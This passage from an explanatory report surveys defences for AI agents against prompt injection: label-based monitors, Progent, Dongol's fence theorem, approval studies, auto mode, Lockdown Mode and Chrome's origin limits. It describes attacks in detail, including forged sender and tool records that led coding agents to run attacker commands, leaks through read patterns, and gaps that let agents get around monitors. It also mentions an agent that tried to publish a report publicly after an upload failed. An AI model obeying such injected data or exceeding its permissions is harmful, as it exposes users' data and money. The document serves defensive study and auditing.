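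The boundary separates apps from each other but doesn't separate trusted from untrusted text. If Maria's mail app can both read and send mail, a hostile email could still misuse it without involving another app.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it enforces | A model's part in the decision | Coverage | Use with an existing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES | Limits on the labels of each call and its arguments | None in the check itself | Actions and direct data leaks | Requires its planner, or Agent Framework for Microsoft's version |
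| RTBAS | Limits on the labels of the text behind each call | A model or neural network selects that text | Actions and data leaks | Partly |
| Progent | Rules on tool names and arguments | Writes and updates the rules, but does not check calls | Actions, and some data leaks | Yes, through a proxy |
| IsolateGPT | Separation between apps | Runs inside each app, but the user permits exchanges | Interference and data leaks between apps | Requires running the apps inside its system |

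Progent is the easiest to add because a user can route an agent's connections to its model and tools through Progent's proxy without changing the agent's code. In a test on OpenHands, a programming agent, this reduced the attack success rate to around 1%. But the proxy cannot control tools built into the agent, so it fails a reference monitor's first requirement unless the developer removes those tools. Developers can instead control them by adding a few lines of Progent's code to the agent.

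Progent offers limited protection against leaks because its rules apply to tool calls, not data. A rule that lets Maria's assistant text her partner also lets it include her account number, unless someone has added a condition on the message's content. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent does not address attacks on the text of the agent's answers.

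Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those controlling an agent's actions often made the agent cost up to three times as much to run, or made it refuse complex tasks too early.

### Wrong labels and arguments of unknown origin

A monitor that uses labels can only be as reliable as its initial labels. A file in Maria's cloud storage may be labelled as trusted because it is in her account, even though a supplier can edit it. The monitor would then treat any instruction the supplier adds as trusted text. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified in enough detail how initial labels are assigned, and they expect deployments to fail at this step.

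Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document's label to "trusted" after an injection classifier has checked it. An attacker who fooled the classifier would then get past the monitor as well.

Rules on arguments don't require labelling, but they don't track where an argument came from. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and the rule-writing model allows one payment to the account number in the file. If an attacker has replaced that number, the payment will match the rule. FIDES could block this payment, but like CaMeL, it would also block payment of a genuine invoice.

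Narisetty and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a monitor that tracks where arguments come from and also works with existing agents, but such a monitor has access only to the tools' inputs and outputs. If the model copies an account number from a hostile email into a payment, the monitor might detect the identical digits. If the email instead leads the model to choose a different supplier listed in Maria's own records, the payment contains nothing from the email to match.

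## Judging whether a separation holds: proofs and adaptive tests

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all stopped nearly every attack in their AgentDojo tests, but most of those attacks were older than the defences. The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored well against mostly older attacks. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has written yet, provided the system meets the proof's assumptions. Adaptive tests can reveal when a system doesn't meet those assumptions, and can find harms that the proof doesn't cover.

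### What counts as a leak

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Brijesh Dongol (2026) proves whether an injection can make a range of small model agents leak data. His framework, PlanTERS, covers plan-then-execute agents with a runtime monitor that checks each read of untrusted content as well as each tool call.

The classic standard for such proofs is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. Suppose Maria wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her free hours. The replies depend on her private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it does what she asked. Someone could specify what the assistant may release, but they would have to write a new list for every task.

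Some obeyed injections are not leaks, so counting them all as leaks would also be wrong. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to send him Maria's free hours and it obeys, he learns only what he could have learned by asking for a meeting.

Relative security instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Researchers first used this comparison for processors that run instructions ahead of time, the source of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. Dongol defines a leak as a pair of runs, r₁ and r₂:

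leak(r₁, r₂, s₁, s₂): Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Sec stands for the user's secrets, Act for what the attacker sends and Obs for what he observes. The attacker sends the same thing in both runs but sees different results, so he can tell s₁ from s₂. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks the difference between every such pair of secrets, though the attacker may need to send it a different email.

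By this test, sending the free hours is acceptable, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send them too. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. If an assistant tells anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right, an injection that makes it send the whole PIN would still count as relatively secure, because for any two PINs there is some guess that distinguishes them. He defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this case.

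### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes tools away from the agent. Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted data, a fence permanently revokes every tool an injection can call. This holds for every plan and any wording of the injection. The monitor silently denies each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown.

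When Maria asks for a summary of her inbox, the fence would remove the mail and web tools as the assistant opens the first email. It could still display the summary. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program that overwrites a variable could make a later, planned message carry a secret.
- The model's decision to obey does not depend on the secret or on the monitor's answers.
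- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refused. The proof also compares only runs in which equally many messages reach him between reads.
- The task ends. For an assistant that runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.

The fence would also prevent Maria's assistant from replying to an email after reading it. Under the theorem, this is not a failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that denies every call passes, so a defender has to measure task completion separately.

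Dongol shows why timing matters with three plans for an agent that can send messages. Each plan reads an untrusted email, reads a secret and locks the sending tool, but in a different order:

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |
| Middle fence | Email, lock, secret | Data the agent already held |
| Late fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret, and data the agent already held |

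The middle fence stops the agent from sending anything once it has read the secret. But Maria's account number is in her assistant's prompt from the start, so an injection could make the assistant send it before that restriction takes effect.

An assistant that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email. Dongol proves that the monitor can safely return them at the start of a new session if everything the model kept from untrusted content has been cleared. ChatGPT's long-term memory broke this condition in an attack published in 2024, in which a hostile web page made ChatGPT store an instruction that it loaded into later conversations.

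### Verdicts on the dual LLM pattern

Without labels, the assistant described earlier, whose reader can quote private notes in a reply to a stranger, fails Dongol's test. CaMeL-style labels make it secure whatever the reader does. The draft is based on private notes, so it gets a private label and the monitor refuses to send it. But the monitor also refuses every honest reply, which makes the agent useless for this task. If the attacker can see the refused message, for example in a public error log, the agent leaks again.

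In the third version, the plan sends the reader a question and then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the label check. A corrupted reader can base its answer on the notes and so reveal one bit of them. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model that mode.

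An auditor needs to know more than whether a product separates its planner from its reader and uses labels, because the same labels protected one plan but not another.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A monitor can also ask the user for permission. Suppose Maria approves a reply, and the monitor records this as permission for the assistant to send any one message. An injection can then make the assistant send her account number. The monitor would then block the reply she approved, because the injected message has used up the permission.

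If Maria instead approves the exact message, an injected call gets through only if it is identical to that message. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages. An attacker who can also measure precisely when messages are sent could learn whether a secret is identical to her reply, because the injected copy would go out one step earlier. This could matter for a secret with few possible values, such as "yes" or "no", but it matters little for an account number.

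Even an exact approval can go wrong if the tool changes before the call runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. If a call to create a code repository does not specify visibility, version 1.4 makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. If an operator returned to the older version while such a call was waiting for approval, the call would create a public repository instead of a private one.

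In a test with a hosted OpenAI model and a made-up tool, Kim and Kang changed the tool's default while calls were waiting. All 12 waiting calls had the new effect, although their text had not changed. Stating the visibility explicitly prevents the GitHub error. As a more general fix, Kim and Kang propose that when the model writes a call, the system should record which version of the tool may carry it out.

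### Six rules for a monitor

Dongol draws six practical rules from his cases, each subject to the assumptions of the proof behind it:

1. Revoke tools at the first untrusted read.
2. Control reads as well as calls. An injection can make the agent open one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret, and the server's log then reveals which.
3. Approve exact calls, not tools.
4. If the agent may send only a limited number of messages, have it send them before untrusted content arrives. Otherwise an injection can use up the limit first.
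5. Return revoked tools only in a fresh session.
6. Don't let refusals reveal what the agent tried to send.

Dongol produced the proofs, about 31,600 lines in total, with the help of Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked all of them. The conclusions therefore follow from the definitions, but they apply to a real product only if it meets the proofs' assumptions. For example, every tool call and read must go through the monitor, so an agent with an unmonitored browser does not qualify.

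The framework also covers only leaks. Maria's assistant can still satisfy the theorem if an injection makes it pay a false invoice or delete a contract. Dongol leaves out teams of agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. Many agents work this way, including the ones Progent is designed to protect, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere.

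### An independent adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 with an attack designed for it. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit it.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with every attack goal in that setting, and ran the whole test three times:

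| Measure | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Task completion under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This probably reflects the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. They used a single template and did not optimise its wording. They also did not try an attack that needs only tools the rules already allow, which would be the obvious way around a monitor like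 Progent.

The office tasks add nothing to the comparison because no attack on them worked, even without a defence. The small model read the injected text but still answered the user's question. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Progent did not affect task completion in banking, but it cut completion by more than half in Slack and by about half in the office tasks. Defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules, so these losses may not apply to a current commercial agent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, whose security products are based on this kind of monitor.

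Ma and colleagues provide some further support, using an attacker that did not know which defence it faced. On GPT-4o-mini, they singled out five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Rewritten attacks raised the rate against all of them except Progent.

### Forged data instead of instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that forge the data an agent relies on, such as an email's sender or the record of an earlier tool call.

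Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay the invoice her accountant sent. The mail tool returns each email as a record with separate fields for the sender and the text. An attacker sends an email whose text includes what looks like a second record, with the accountant as the sender. An ordinary program would read it all as one email from the attacker, but a language model may treat it as two emails and pay the forged invoice as if it were the one Maria meant.

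The team demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial products:

- Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, while reading a web page, clicked on something the attacker had chosen. In the paper's example, an agent that is summarising product reviews presses the "Buy Now" button.
- Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command because a forged record attributed it to one of a project's maintainers.
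- The same three programming agents accepted malicious code because a forged tool result made it appear that they had already reviewed it.

Asking the user for approval did not help. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without showing what it would click on. The programming agents explained their requests using the forged data, so a user would have seen a convincing reason to agree. The team reported the flaws to the companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them.

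Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2 and several defences:

| Defence | Success of forged data | Task completion without attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which classifies incoming text | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
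| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any of these configurations, and 0.2% with no added defence. A supplier who tested only injected instructions could therefore report an excellent score for an agent even though forged data misleads it half the time.

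Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks because they contained nothing that looked like an injected instruction. AlignmentCheck let 94 through because the agent was still doing the user's task. CaMeL without policies is essentially a dual LLM system, and forged records led its reader to return the wrong values. Progent blocked an attack only when one of its rules happened to restrict the forged value.

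The team found that CaMeL's normal mode did worse than it should have because it dropped the labels when the reader extracted a value from a tool's result, so the policies treated untrusted values as trusted. They consider this a bug and reported it. Strict mode stopped every attack, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Part of that loss may be because the team had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user.

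Using random field names as a protection takes fewer resources. The agent's code adds unpredictable characters to each field name, so the attacker cannot imitate a genuine one. This works well when the agent looks up a particular field, but it fails when the agent processes a whole list, such as when adding up transactions, because the model may include a forged entry regardless of its field names.

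The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its data. He can often learn this by reading an open-source tool's code or by running the agent himself. If the format exists only on the supplier's servers, he has to extract it from the model, which may not work.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo also makes some defences look more practical than they are, because most of its tasks let the agent plan every step in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks require the agent to change its plan. Figures from Costa and colleagues imply that about 20 tasks have steps that depend on what the agent reads, so the count depends on the definition.

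AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and all of them require the agent to adapt. The agent must also follow helpful instructions from outside sources. For example, a shop may not complete an order until the agent enters a code from a new email. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences on these tasks. The table gives task completion without attacks and the attack success rate over 560 test cases:

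| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks | GPT-4o: attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, because its planner could not write a program for steps it did not yet know about. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that gets nothing done gives an attacker few opportunities. A better model doesn't solve this problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL.

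With an average of 33 tools to consider, the model that writes Progent's rules often gave the agent the wrong permissions. The errors accumulated during long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also makes a plan in advance but checks departures from it instead of forbidding them all. It did better, though some of the same researchers built it.

CaMeL and Progent both rely on asking the user for confirmation, but the team told every agent to finish its task without asking, so the results describe unsupervised agents. The agents could probably complete some of the failed tasks if a person approved the extra steps. The attack figures are also weak evidence of security because the main test used one well-known attack template. Even without any defence, that template succeeded at most 5% of the time against newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

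Tasks that leave the action open are also the most exposed to attack. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that leave details to be read from a document, and requests to do whatever the document asks. Attacks succeeded much more often with the last kind, which includes Maria's request to deal with whatever her business partner needs.

### What an auditor should ask to see

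These papers suggest several things that an auditor should request from the supplier or developer of an agent:

- **A description of the attacker.** It should state what he can send, what he knows about the policies, and whether he can see refusals or measure timing. Some of Dongol's agents are secure against one attacker and leak to another.
- **A list of every route around the monitor.** This includes built-in browsers, images that load automatically, and memory that lasts between sessions. The auditor can have the agent read a harmless outside email, then try each revoked tool and check that the monitor refuses it.
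- **Tests with forged data.** The supplier should test false senders, false list entries and false tool results as well as injected instructions. If the system uses labels, the auditor should check that a value keeps its label after the reader has extracted it.
- **Results for the same attacks without the defence.** If an attack fails against the undefended agent, as in the office tasks of Narisetty and colleagues, its failure against the defended one proves nothing.
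- **An adaptive test by someone independent.** Narisetty and colleagues recommend attacks that optimise their wording against the monitor, forge the source of data, trick the user into approving an action, and look for indirect leaks. At least one attack should use only tools that the policy permits.
- **Task completion on realistic work.** The tasks should include some whose next step depends on what the agent reads. The supplier should also report how often the agent asked for approval and how many extra model calls it made.
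- **A sample approval request.** It should show the exact action and the original data behind it, not just the model's explanation. The auditor should also ask whether the approval still applies if the tool is updated before the call runs.

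## When untrusted text must decide the action: approvals, network limits and the place left for DLP

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, because the next step in each task depended on text that CaMeL's planner could not read. Developers who want an agent to do such work must let untrusted text influence its actions. They can then limit the damage by asking a person to approve each action, restricting where data can go, or removing features.

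### Three tasks that resist a fixed plan

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to her calendar. A planner can handle this, as in the FIDES example, by having a reader fill in the details. The plan no longer works if the email also asks her to move another appointment or confirm on a booking page. Even without those requests, a stranger can still put an event with his own text into her calendar, because she asked the assistant to create it.

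A programmer might ask an agent to run a project's tests and fix whatever fails. The error report determines which file to edit and may name a missing package to install, so a planner that cannot read the report cannot choose the repair. But if the report names a malicious package, an agent that reads it may install that package, since installing packages is a normal part of the work.

The planner cannot predict which buttons and forms will appear on an unfamiliar website. The branching programs of Foerster and colleagues can handle cookie notices and failed clicks, which occur on almost every site, but not a page whose own instructions determine the next steps, such as an application form with unusual requirements.

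A program that anticipates every screen still needs a reader to find the right button. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on Foerster and colleagues' design. The user wanted to vote for a particular forum post, but text on the page gave the reader a false location for the button, and the program clicked there without any change to its steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes accepting certain values only from the user's request or an authorised source that the system can verify. If the request is too vague, the planner should ask the user, which it did in 20 of 22 such test cases.

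Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks in which untrusted text must decide the action the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has worked out which of them can be made secure. In CaMeL and RTBAS, the user decides whether to approve the action, so an attacker can try to deceive the user.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

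In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. The planted commands are better evidence, although the testers were not working on their own code and so had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

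According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

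Another group began by writing standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. It blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% in the first group. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A "never" rule works even when the user is not paying attention, but participants chose it only 16 times.

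The study included no attacks, and some of the excessive actions looked helpful. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with standing rules after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the high approval rates.

### Showing people what they are approving

An approval request can look harmless because the dangerous step happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor, and neither the file name nor the recipient looks wrong.

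The team gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
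| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. They made only 12 decisions each, so the study does not show how well they would do after a day of approval prompts.

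These results support asking for approval rarely and showing the evidence each time. For Maria's meeting, the screen could show the proposed event, everyone who would receive an invitation, and the original email. Tying her approval to that exact tool call would prevent an attacker from using the approval for something else, but it would not help if she approved a bad event without reading the details.

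### Using a model as the approver

In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which screens tool calls with a classifier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study and did not get worse during long sessions. It missed only six commands that the human testers had refused.

It still allowed 11%, as Willison points out. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Auto mode therefore approves actions more reliably than a tired person, but it cannot guarantee that an agent repairing a program won't run something harmful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

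A sandbox does not depend on a model's judgement. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring. For example, a programmer who wants the agent to install packages has to give it network access.

### Lists of permitted sites

In an experiment by Lan and colleagues, a domain allow-list, which lets the agent contact only named websites, stopped every transfer, but the attacker's server was not on the list. They warn that a real attacker could take over a permitted site or use one that redirects requests elsewhere.

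Attackers can use some permitted sites to get data out without any such trick. Willison reports that the default list of permitted sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a service where anyone can create an address and record the requests it receives. A code-sharing site or public forum could serve the same purpose if the agent can post there. An auditor should therefore check, for each permitted site, whether a stranger could see what the agent sends to it.

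A short list of allowed sites would suit Maria's calendar assistant, which may not need the web at all. A programming agent needs access to package sites, where strangers can publish. An agent that explores unfamiliar websites needs access to sites that nobody has put on the list yet.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the full web address instead of the domain. An independent crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of public addresses. If the address the agent is about to open exactly matches one in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

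An address containing Maria's account number would almost certainly not be in the index, even on a well-known site. The same is true of a genuine booking link that a client created just for her, so she would have to decide whether to open it. OpenAI chose this method partly because strict domain lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them.

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning can show the user what information the agent would send. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, a tool for longer investigations.

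An agent's choice of public pages can still leak a little information, like the covert channels described earlier. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address, which would reduce this leak but not eliminate it. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and could leave it out of a new feature. The check doesn't protect against false or hostile content on a page that is already public.

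### A fresh session for each item

As in the map-reduce pattern, Maria's assistant could process each email separately, in a new session containing only that email, her request and the tools needed. A hostile email could still create a false calendar event, but it could not reach her other messages. This works well for sorting mail or adding meetings, where each item is mostly independent.

It works less well for repairing code, where the agent has to remember what it has already tried. It also does not protect anything inside the session. If every session's prompt includes Maria's account number, every hostile email gives an attacker a chance to steal it.

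The session must also start without notes or memories from earlier emails, the same condition that Dongol's proof sets for returning revoked tools.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February for organisations, and the company extended it to personal accounts from June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists its effects:

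| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images from the web | Off |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Apps in personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow |
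| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Using stored pages means that no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker cannot read data from one. Willison wrote in June that the mode "looks really good to me". Neither of OpenAI's two pages about the mode reports an attack test, though the main restrictions are in code and do not depend on a model recognising an attack.

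The mode prevents much of the work in the three examples. It turns off agent mode, so ChatGPT cannot navigate an unfamiliar website. On a personal account, ChatGPT may also be unable to add Maria's meeting. The mode does not protect a programming agent in Codex, which has separate network settings, including a list of permitted domains.

In managed workspaces, protection depends heavily on the administrator, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off every app. OpenAI advises against letting an app make changes that an attacker could see. A private calendar entry may therefore be acceptable, but an event that sends an invitation to an outsider is riskier. Personal accounts let users switch the mode off for individual chats, so an auditor should also check for this.

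### Chrome's limits on sites

Chrome's agent has to use live websites, so Google takes a different approach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins. An origin is roughly a website's address, which browsers already use to keep sites apart. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on those on the second.

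Suppose Maria asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The agent could be allowed to read the recipe site, and to both read and use the shop's site. It would have no access to her bank's site, so a hostile recipe could not make it open her account. A component that does not see web content decides which origins are relevant to the task.

The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could act and left out the design's separate limit on what it could read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes restricting the agent to relevant origins but does not mention a separate read-only list. A company that relies on the reading limit should ask Google whether it is active.

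Origin restrictions also cannot distinguish between two authors on the same site. A hostile product review has the same origin as the shop, and the forum attack in *Secure-CUA* took place within a single site. Chrome therefore adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. But it has less context than the planner, so it may not detect a click on the wrong post.

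Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits banking and medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" for purchases and messages, which is a weaker promise. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate.

### Harm through text alone

Suppose an email makes Maria's assistant write, in a summary she asked for, that a supplier has changed its bank details. Maria then opens her banking app and pays the false account herself. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail, browse or pay would not have prevented the loss, because the assistant only displayed a summary.

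Similar failures can occur in professional work. In one test in *SecPO* (2026), an attacker added text to a hospital tool's description. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign then gave the wrong diagnosis, while one trained with the paper's own method gave the right one. In another test, the injected text was an instruction to include discriminatory factors in a criminal sentencing recommendation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

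People rarely notice such manipulation. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents in nine scenarios. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In one scenario, a hidden note in an applicant's CV biased the agent's hiring advice. Some scenarios also involved harmful tool calls, so these figures don't measure detection of false text alone.

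Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made participants trust the agent more. Warnings were useful when they interrupted the work and made checking easy. For Maria, the summary could show the supplier's original email beside any change to bank details. She would still need to call the supplier on a number she already had, because the email could be false.

### What DLP adds beside isolation

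Accidents are the best reason to keep DLP. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No attacker was involved, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner would not have helped. Auto mode stopped the public upload. A DLP rule could also have stopped it if the report had a confidential label or contained data in a known format.

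DLP also covers people and ordinary software, which an agent's runtime monitor does not. Berschadski says that in Chrome's paid business version, DLP policies apply to employees and their agents, alongside the origin limits and the critic.

The records are also useful after an incident. If Maria's company learned that an attack had been working against its assistant for a month, investigators could use DLP logs to find which messages contained account numbers and where they went. Chrome's browsing history marks the background pages that an agent visited, which helps them distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. OpenAI offers eligible organisations separate logs of app use and shared data.

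Investigators need the record of every tool call as well as the DLP matches, because DLP may miss a disguised account number. A month without DLP alerts is therefore weak evidence that no data was stolen, and no evidence that the agent paid the right supplier, kept the right files or gave Maria an accurate summary.

A company should set the agent's permissions as if an attacker could get past the DLP rules. If Maria's assistant does not need her account number to add a meeting, removing the number from that session prevents it from leaking there in any format. DLP can then check the tasks that do need the number, such as sending invoices.
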